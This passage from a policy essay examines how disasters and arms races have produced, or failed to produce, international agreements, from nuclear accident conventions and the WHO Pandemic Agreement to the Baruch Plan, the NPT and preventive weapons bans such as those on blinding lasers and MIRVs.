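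Operators elsewhere built a worldwide equivalent only after Chernobyl. On 15 May 1989, nearly all of the 150 organisations that ran nuclear plants, from 31 countries, met in Moscow to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's main electricity generator and became WANO's first chairman, told them, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us" (*Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*, Los Angeles Times, 15 May 1989).

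Many of WANO's programmes copied INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. The two bodies also shared some people. Zack Pate, a former submarine commander, helped found WANO and became chairman emeritus of both, according to the Naval Submarine League. By 1989, the operators deciding what to join could look at nearly ten years of American experience.

The guidelines had a similar history. In both cases, people took a modest step in response to Three Mile Island, and others extended it after a worse accident. The Option Space compares this to the Cuban missile crisis, which was followed by narrow agreements and later by broader ones. A crisis that produces no treaty can still make a later treaty easier to write, provided somebody does the work in between.

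Voluntary bodies can take longer to set up than treaties. WANO took three years, compared with five months for the Chernobyl conventions. Voluntary bodies also depend on companies continuing to join. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but several nuclear start-ups are now reluctant to join, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

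COVID-19 did far more harm than any nuclear accident. Governments recorded more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020. In December 2021, its members agreed to negotiate a treaty, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the declaration.

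The agreement is legally binding on paper, but governments cannot yet put it into effect because they have not finished one of its annexes, on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under such a system, a country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that others develop from them.

Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that negotiators have been unable to agree on the terms of the pandemic annex since July 2025. African governments want countries or regions to keep control of their samples and data. Manufacturers would have to accept a data access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. One counterargument is that manufacturers may be able to obtain the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan,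 speaking for its region, replied that this is no substitute for lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return.

A session in September 2026 again ended without consensus. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. But Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the final stage of the treaty talks, warned in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that long negotiations lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start. The governments now aim to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they meet that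 date, more than seven years will have passed since the emergency began, and countries will still have to ratify the agreement.

Young's veil of uncertainty helps explain the contrast with Chernobyl. In 1986, a European government with reactors could imagine having the next accident or being downwind of it, and a duty to give warning would be a small burden either way. Governments negotiating the pandemic annex already know whether they have a large vaccine industry. They are arguing over who gets scarce medicines and on what terms. Poorer countries have a clear idea of what to expect, because wealthy countries secured most of the early COVID-19 vaccines.

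WHO members completed one binding reform sooner, amending the International Health Regulations in 2024. They had last revised these rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. The Option Space treats the 2005 revision as less than a new treaty, but the regulations are legally binding. Counting only new treaties would leave out both reforms.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | COVID-19 |
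|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm across borders | None significant | Fallout and contaminated food in Europe | Traces of radiation | Deaths in nearly every country |
| Institution | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA | WHO |
| Existing texts | Model assistance agreements of 1967 | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Conventions and voluntary safety standards | International Health Regulations |
| Politics | Board preferred guidelines | Soviet government newly open, duties cheap | Split over compulsory reviews | Split over pathogens and vaccines |
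| Result | Guidelines in 1984 and 1985 | Two binding conventions in five months | Voluntary plan in six months | Regulations amended in 2024, treaty adopted in 2025 but unfinished |

### Two explanations

The Option Space reviewed several "warning shots", by which it means events that make extreme future risks vivid to politicians and the public. It includes discoveries and demonstrations such as the ozone hole and the release of ChatGPT. It suggests that such an event is more likely to produce an international agreement when five conditions already hold:

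- **Institutional capacity:** a body with technical expertise can bring governments together and draft a treaty.
- **Clear attribution:** nobody can seriously dispute what caused the harm.
- **Transnational harm:** the damage directly affects several countries.
- **Political alignment:** governments' incentives favour cooperation enough to overcome their rivalries.
- **Available solutions:** technical or policy responses are ready for use.

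*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch". It also stresses how leaders frame a crisis, whether others accept the authority of the people in charge, and whether incentives stay aligned long enough for reforms to last.

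The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the main example of a crisis that produced international agreement. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to act. The G20 group of large economies became the main forum for economic policy. Governments also created the Financial Stability Board, though it replaced an existing forum.

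Wilkinson and colleagues contrast this with WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017, it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but few international rules followed, which they attribute to there being no institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

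The nuclear cases support part of this argument. Existing guidelines and an existing agency clearly helped governments to move fast in 1986. But the same agency existed in 1979 and 2011, and the WHO existed in 2020, so an institution can make a quick agreement possible without making it likely. Governments don't always need one to get a text signed either. They agreed a new treaty on ship safety within two years of the *Titanic* disaster, with no earlier convention to build on. That treaty never took full effect, so the example only partly counts against Chatham House's argument.

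The five conditions do not easily explain Fukushima. Its cause was clear, the IAEA was available, and review missions had been running since the 1980s. But the accident caused less cross-border harm than Chernobyl and, more importantly, governments were not politically aligned. An institution was also available for COVID-19, and the cross-border harm was extensive, though the origin of the virus remained disputed. In both cases, governments disagreed about what they were being asked to give up.

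Political alignment therefore seems to explain the most, but it is the hardest condition to test. If we infer alignment from the fact that governments signed, we can never show that the explanation is wrong. An analyst would have to measure alignment before the agreement, for example from governments' stated positions or how heavily the proposed duties would burden each of them.

There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the five conditions. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives 32 possible combinations, but The Option Space examines only four cases in detail, selected partly because they are well documented and often mentioned in debates about AI. It describes its findings as a rough map, not a predictive model.

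### Can anyone recognise a window in advance?

A study that starts from well-known disasters makes accidents seem more likely to lead to treaties than they are, because it leaves out those that drew less attention. Fischer mentions accidents at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 and at another Chernobyl reactor in 1982 that had revealed major weaknesses in the reactor design before the 1986 disaster. Neither led to an international agreement.

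With hindsight, we say that a policy window opened in May 1986 because we know that agreements followed in September. An observer at the ministerial conference of June 2011 would have seen a severe accident, worldwide public concern, a capable agency and a director general with a plan. By Kingdon's account, that looks like an open window, yet the strongest proposals were gone within three months. If we then say that the window was never open, the concept fits any outcome and can't help us predict which crises will produce agreements.

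The political scientist Thomas Birkland addressed part of this difficulty in *Focusing events, mobilization, and agenda setting* (1998). He defined "potential" focusing events as sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. An analyst can identify these before knowing what follows. Birkland found that their effect on the political agenda varied with the type of event and how interested groups were organised.

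That makes attention somewhat predictable, but Birkland studied domestic politics in the United States, where an issue can rise up the agenda without leading to a new law, let alone a treaty. The multiple streams literature is little more help with forecasting, because scholars use Kingdon's terms loosely.

A better test would start with every nuclear accident or disease outbreak above a fixed level of severity, including the forgotten ones. Researchers would record the conditions at the time of each event before looking at what governments agreed to. They would also need to distinguish between types of obligation, because a promise to share information is much easier to obtain than an agreement to allow inspections.

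The cases so far support modest expectations. In the weeks after a disaster, it is reasonable to expect governments to adopt undemanding duties that officials have already written down. It is much less reasonable to expect them to accept outside control that they refused before, or to agree quickly on who pays.

### Rules made in a hurry

An agreement reached during a crisis may also be bad. After Chernobyl, European governments hastily set very different limits on radioactivity in food, so one country might reject strawberries that another considered safe. International bodies did not recommend common limits for trade until 1989.

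Speed can also exclude the people affected. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries suffered from the financial crisis but had little say in the new banking rules, because richer economies dominated the bodies that wrote them.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 produced binding international rules faster than any of the disasters above. On 28 September, the United Nations Security Council required every member state to make financing terrorism a crime, among many other measures. The Council could act quickly because its 15 members can bind all other UN members without a new treaty. But the resolution did not define terrorism, and human rights groups objected that governments could use the new powers against their political opponents.

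## Why did nuclear control fail in 1946 and partly succeed in the 1960s?

The US atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 were a triggering event that no government could ignore. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had each proposed a plan to eliminate nuclear weapons, but their negotiators never reconciled the two. In the 1960s, the two governments agreed on much narrower rules, which are still in force.

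### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy in November 1945. The Soviet Union agreed in December that a United Nations commission should study the subject, so the American government needed a plan to present to the commission. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee that gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, and their best-known member was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

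In March 1946, after seven weeks of work, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The report rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors because power stations and bombs use mostly the same materials and plants. An inspector who found a uranium plant would have to work out what its owners meant to do with it. Under the proposal, any plant in national hands that could make bomb material would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

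Governments could still run laboratories and power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). A treaty based on the report might have contained a far more serious technical mistake than the outdated wavelength in the Berlin radio convention.

The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no government could gain a monopoly by seizing the plants on its own territory. The consultants thought a government that seized its plants would need about a year to build enough bombs to pose a serious threat, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the United States Congress. That year was the plan's response window, the time other states would have to detect and answer a breach before it gave the violator a decisive advantage.

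The consultants had much less to say about how to get from an American monopoly to international ownership. They thought the order and timing of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked, so diplomats could settle them later. Acheson's committee made them add a section on stages. Vannevar Bush, a committee member who had run American military research during the war, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union still had a large army. If the United States gave up the bomb in a single step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power.

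The final report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. It also reassured American readers that their country would still have its nuclear plants if the scheme collapsed halfway.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). He kept the idea of an international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

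Baruch's main addition was swift penalties for any state that broke the rules, and he wanted to stop the permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing them. The United States had itself insisted on a veto when governments drafted the UN Charter a year earlier. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed adding penalties because they thought them politically unworkable. Punishing a great power would in practice mean going to war with it, which would be hard under any voting rule.

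Baruch also made the American side of the bargain explicitly conditional. As Evatt told Australia's prime minister in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a control system was working and governments had set up punishments for violations.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different plan five days later. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. One committee would then organise exchanges of scientific information, and another would study ways of checking compliance.

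### Who goes first?

Both plans would have ended with a world without nuclear weapons, but the United States wanted inspection and control in place before it disarmed, while the Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first.

The American plan would have begun with a survey of uranium and other raw materials, which would have shown the United States where Soviet deposits were and how far the Soviet programme could go. The United States could then have stopped cooperating and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans knew little about its uranium resources or its scientific progress. The plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

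If the United States had instead destroyed its bombs first, the Soviet Union could have delayed inspection while it finished its own bomb, and it would still have had the larger army. Truman told Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

Even if both governments preferred a completed agreement to an arms race, each had reason to fear a half-completed agreement more than the race. Negotiators can sometimes solve this problem by dividing the exchange into small steps, so neither side risks much at once. This works badly for sharing information, because a government can restart a factory if the deal collapses, but its rival will still know the locations of any mines it has disclosed.

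In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to let the ban on nuclear weapons and the controls take effect simultaneously, according to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. The offer did not resolve the dispute, because the majority still wanted an authority with much wider powers of ownership and inspection than the Soviet Union would accept.

Verification, or checking that parties keep an agreement, was itself dangerous. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed the location of Soviet nuclear sites, exposing the Soviet Union to attack. The Soviet Union had reason to fear this, because several American generals and commentators favoured striking its nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. By one account, the philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar argument in a speech.

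### Deadlock

In July 1946, Gromyko told the commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific the same month, which made its offer to give them up less credible.

The Soviet position moved a little. Russian archives described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin agreed in November to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals. But Soviet negotiators later accepted only periodic visits to plants that governments had declared, and had almost no answer to secret plants.

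On 30 December, the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote did not decide whether it would take effect.

The commission wrote two more reports, and in the third, in May 1948, it admitted that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly that Baruch had offered to give up. The General Assembly suspended the commission's work that November.

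### Was there ever a real window?

Two of Kingdon's three streams were in place in 1946, since the problem was obvious and the United States had a detailed proposal. The third, politics, is much harder to judge, because the American and Soviet governments both took part in the talks partly for propaganda.

Soviet evidence suggests that an agreement was unlikely in 1946. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko wrote about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. A diplomat's late recollection is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the date of the programme. Stalin's approval of inspection is consistent with this account, since he could gain from looking reasonable whether or not he wanted an agreement.

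American support was also shallow. Baruch's team preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had given up hope by mid-1946. They conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several sufficient causes and removing one would probably not have changed the result. They think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as rough equality between the two powers or a Soviet leadership willing to accept a junior position.

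A better moment for nuclear control may have come in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Stalin had not yet begun his crash programme, and the United States did not yet have a weapon to give up. But Bohr had no plan for inspection or the order of steps, and the allies were still fighting a war. The Acheson–Lilienthal report supplied a plan two years later, but by then the politics had become worse. Political conditions were therefore most promising before a detailed plan existed, though talks in 1944 might still have failed.

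Zaidi and Dafoe still find the episode informative because officials in the state with the nuclear monopoly seriously considered giving it up. The proposed Authority would have intruded on national sovereignty far more than the new United Nations did. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a spectacular technology and a sense of crisis can make such radical ideas respectable. They may still have very few committed supporters, however, and many who backed international control dropped it as soon as it seemed to require a sacrifice.

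Secrecy made it harder for the United States to judge how long its nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he would not discuss, so other officials could not check his reasoning. Bush and the chemist James Conant had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. Officials who believed Groves had little reason to hurry, because they did not expect the United States to lose its bargaining position soon.

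Trust was already falling when the talks began. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 reduced American support for sharing anything, and the American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over eastern Europe and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones. The 1946 talks are also a single case, so they can't show how often radical proposals fail.

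### The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban

By the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each kill millions of people in the other's country. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

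During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate, and Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance on the radio to save time. To avoid such delays, the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". It required no disarmament and no inspectors, and either side would benefit from it in an emergency.

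The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in 1958, under public pressure over radioactive fallout. They could detect explosions in the air from a long way off, but they could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963, it wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would allow two or three.

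Negotiators agreed on a test ban by leaving out underground tests, which would have required inspections. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each party relies on its own instruments to check that the others comply. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks, and the treaty entered into force in October.

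The missile crisis only partly explains this success. The United States and Britain had proposed almost the same partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. As with radio in 1912 and reactor accidents in 1986, an existing draft allowed governments to move quickly when the politics changed. The crisis probably contributed to that change, as did the Soviet Union's open quarrel with China. Both superpowers had also just completed large series of tests, so they gave up less by ending atmospheric testing than they would have a few years earlier.

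The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, and developed new weapons such as multiple-warhead missiles. France and China refused to join because both still wanted to test in the atmosphere.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Meanwhile, more countries were acquiring the bomb. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in October 1964. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) notes that Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Both superpowers now had arsenals, and the bomb's spread gave them a shared interest in keeping it from other countries, which they had lacked in 1946.

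One explanation is that the United States and the Soviet Union first had to become vulnerable to each other, a view that Hatz (2025) attributes to Boudreaux and colleagues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. It fits Zaidi and Dafoe's suggestion that rough equality would have made a bargain easier in 1946. But vulnerability alone does not explain why the Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, several years after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union also objected to an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, which it feared would bring West Germany closer to having a bomb. Serious drafting became possible only as the United States abandoned that plan in the mid-1960s.

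The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA. States with nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on or help others to build them. All parties have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament.

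### Two dates in the treaty

A country counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only if it had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature 18 months after that date. A future cutoff would have encouraged governments to test a bomb before the deadline.

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China gained the most from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which defined nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China had met that cutoff by little more than two years. France and China did not join until 1992, but the definition already covered them, so they could wait without losing their special status.

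India was the clearest loser from the treaty's cut-off date, which recognised China's bomb but ruled out an Indian one. India worried about China, with which it had fought a war in 1962. It refused to sign and tested a device in May 1974, more than seven years too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. It could now join only by giving up its weapons. Israel and Pakistan also stayed out.

West Germany, Italy, Japan and Sweden had the industry to build a bomb and gave up that option by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from their neighbours not to build a bomb either. Most other members gave up little, because they were unlikely to be able to build one.

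The second date limited the length of the commitment. Under the first joint American and Soviet drafts, the treaty would have lasted indefinitely, but Italy and other non-nuclear states were reluctant to accept a permanent unequal arrangement. The final text therefore required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

In May 1995, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear states accepted disarmament principles and a stronger review process, and the conference called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear members gained a more dependable ban on the spread of nuclear weapons, but they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire if the nuclear states failed to disarm.

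### What the later agreements gave up

| | American plan, 1946 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bombs | United States gives them up after controls are working | All parties keep them | Five states keep them |
| Main duty | Hand dangerous plants to an international authority | Test only underground | Do not spread or acquire nuclear weapons |
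| Verification | International ownership and inspectors | Each state's own instruments | IAEA inspections in non-nuclear states |
| Punishment | Security Council penalties without a veto | None specified | None specified, and the veto remains |

The later agreements were easier to reach largely because they avoided the question of who should disarm first. Neither superpower had to give up a bomb or let foreigners search its territory for secret nuclear plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required intrusive inspections only in countries that had agreed not to have nuclear weapons.

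This is close to what Rabitz's theory predicts for a mature technology. By 1968, the superpowers had built their defence plans around nuclear weapons, and the rules they could agree on left those weapons in place. An agreement in 1946 would have had far fewer bombs to remove, but governments could not reach one.

The narrower rules still seem to have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Vermeer counts only ten states that have ever built them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. That is well below Kennedy's forecast, although the forecast may have been too high. Some countries would probably have gone without the bomb anyway because of its cost or because the United States had promised to defend them.

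### The treaty after its 2026 review

Members meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. Their latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document. Elbahtimy notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. Members last adopted a final document in 2010.

The immediate dispute was over Iran. According to diplomats quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States insisted on language criticising Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reported that the conference president prepared four drafts but decided not to submit the last one for adoption.

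Disarmament was the older problem. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about it. According to IPS News, the final draft had already weakened much of the language about their obligations. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) explains that the draft would mainly have reaffirmed commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010, but states still could not reach consensus on it.

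Kimball (2026) finds in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that governments still voice strong support for the treaty but have done too little to carry it out. Its legal duties do not depend on the review conferences, and since 1995 it has had no expiry date. A member can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

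## Can a weapon be banned before armies depend on it?

A preventive ban is an agreement to prohibit a weapon, or a particular use of one, before states have deployed it widely. Governments should find such a ban easier to accept because they have few weapons to destroy and few soldiers trained to use them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, came when the superpowers already depended on nuclear weapons.

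### Antarctica, 1959

In the 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952, an Argentine party at Hope Bay fired over the heads of British men trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but built research stations there for a joint scientific programme in 1957–58.

Twelve states, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent, as well as all nuclear explosions. It leaves the territorial claims unresolved, and armed forces may still carry supplies for scientists.

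Military planners lost very little from the ban. The continent was far from any likely target, and a garrison there would have been extremely expensive to supply. Governments mainly worried that a rival might set up a base there, and the ban addressed that worry.

The treaty also gives its leading members the right to inspect any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted this in 1959 while refusing similar inspections at home, presumably because inspecting polar stations would reveal nothing about its defences there. States have inspected one another's stations since the 1960s, and none has used Antarctica as a military base.

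### Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967

By the early 1960s, both superpowers could launch heavy satellites, so putting a nuclear bomb in orbit was a realistic next step. The United Nations General Assembly asked states in 1963 not to do so, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 turned the request into a legal obligation. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space. It does not ban missiles that pass through space on the way to a target, or conventional weapons in orbit.

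Ground-based missiles were already better weapons than satellites. They could be launched at any time and reach the other superpower in about half an hour, whereas a satellite passes over a given target only at certain times and is hard to repair. Even so, President Johnson had to push the treaty through against military resistance, as Kieninger (2016) notes in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*.

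The treaty has no inspections for satellites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) reports that American officials expected their own intelligence agencies to spot a violation. A 1966 American report concluded that it would be "extremely difficult to conceal such a program".

The Soviet Union soon exploited a gap in the rule. In 1969, it deployed a missile that would send a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. The American government accepted that this did not break the treaty. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied this but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. No state is known to have placed a nuclear weapon in orbit.

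### Biological weapons, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention was only partly preventive. Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all developed them. But no major army relied on them to win a war.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. They act slowly and are hard to control, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A cheap weapon of mass killing would mainly help weaker countries. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could work over large areas, so Nixon gave up a potentially effective weapon that the United States did not need.

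The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

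Inspections would have been difficult. According to War on the Rocks, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, disagreeing over commercial confidentiality, research on defences against biological attack, and export controls, before the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

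### Blinding lasers, 1995

By the early 1990s, several countries had developed lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. A Chinese company offered a portable one for sale in 1995, and the United States Army had prototypes. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) campaigned for a ban. The American defence department opposed the ban until shortly before governments agreed on it.

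Countries adopted the ban in October 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which members can add rules on particular weapons. The protocol bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept every kind of laser they relied on, because the protocol doesn't ban lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or damage enemy sensors, even if these sometimes injure people's eyes.

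The protocol has no inspections either, but large numbers of blinded soldiers would be hard to hide from doctors and journalists. No army is known to have made blinding lasers a standard weapon. It is hard to say how much the ban contributed to this restraint, because armies had other ways to disable soldiers.

### The missed ban on multiple warheads

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and aim each at a different target. Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet missile defences. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add firepower, since the United States could multiply its warheads without building more missiles.

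Critics thought MIRVs would make nuclear war more likely. One missile with several accurate warheads could destroy several enemy missiles on the ground, so each side would have a reason to fire first in a crisis. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, replied that this danger applied mainly to land-based missiles. Both sides also had missiles on submarines, which would mostly survive a surprise attack.

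The first tests took place on 16 August 1968, when two new missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III, flew from Cape Kennedy. Time's *Two for the Arsenal* reported that both flights were almost perfect and that such missiles might carry as many as ten warheads each. A few days later, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the arms talks Johnson had hoped to open that autumn did not take place.

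A ban on flight tests would have been the easiest way to stop MIRVs. Engineers need many test flights before commanders can rely on the weapon, so a state that stopped testing early would not have a dependable MIRV. Its rival could see that the tests had stopped, because full-range tests take place in the open, where radar and satellites can observe the missile releasing its warheads.

A test ban would achieve much less once engineers had proven the design, because a state could obey the ban while fitting that design to hundreds of missiles. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official whom Potter quotes, told a Senate committee that several small warheads could replace one large one without changing how the missile looked from outside. Inspectors would have to open the nose cone or X-ray it at close range, which neither government was likely to allow.

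The opportunity was therefore already shrinking when Nixon took office in January 1969. By June, according to Kieninger, the United States had tested the Minuteman missile with MIRVs seven times and planned 21 more tests over the next year. Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, proposed that both countries stop where they were, with no MIRVs, no missile defences and no additional missiles.

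The military objected. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Wheeler (1969) told the defence secretary that American forces needed MIRVs to get through Soviet defences and to cover a growing number of targets. He accepted that the United States could detect full-range tests like those the Soviet Union had carried out so far, but was less sure it could detect other methods of testing. He also warned that the Soviet Union might be suspicious of a moratorium if it thought the Americans had already proved the technology.

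Nixon wanted to keep the American lead and did not let Smith propose the ban. In April 1970, the two governments made incompatible offers. The United States proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs but not their production, and insisted on inspections that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. The United States had already tested MIRVs, so its own proposal would have let it go on making them while barring the Soviet Union from the tests it still needed.

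The United States deployed its first MIRVs in mid-1970. SALT I, signed in 1972, limited missile launchers but not warheads. The United States kept 1,710 land- and submarine-based missiles from 1967 to 1975, while its warhead count rose sharply. In June 1972, Kissinger's deputy put the totals at about 5,900 American and 3,700 Soviet warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles, so the American advantage lasted only a few years.

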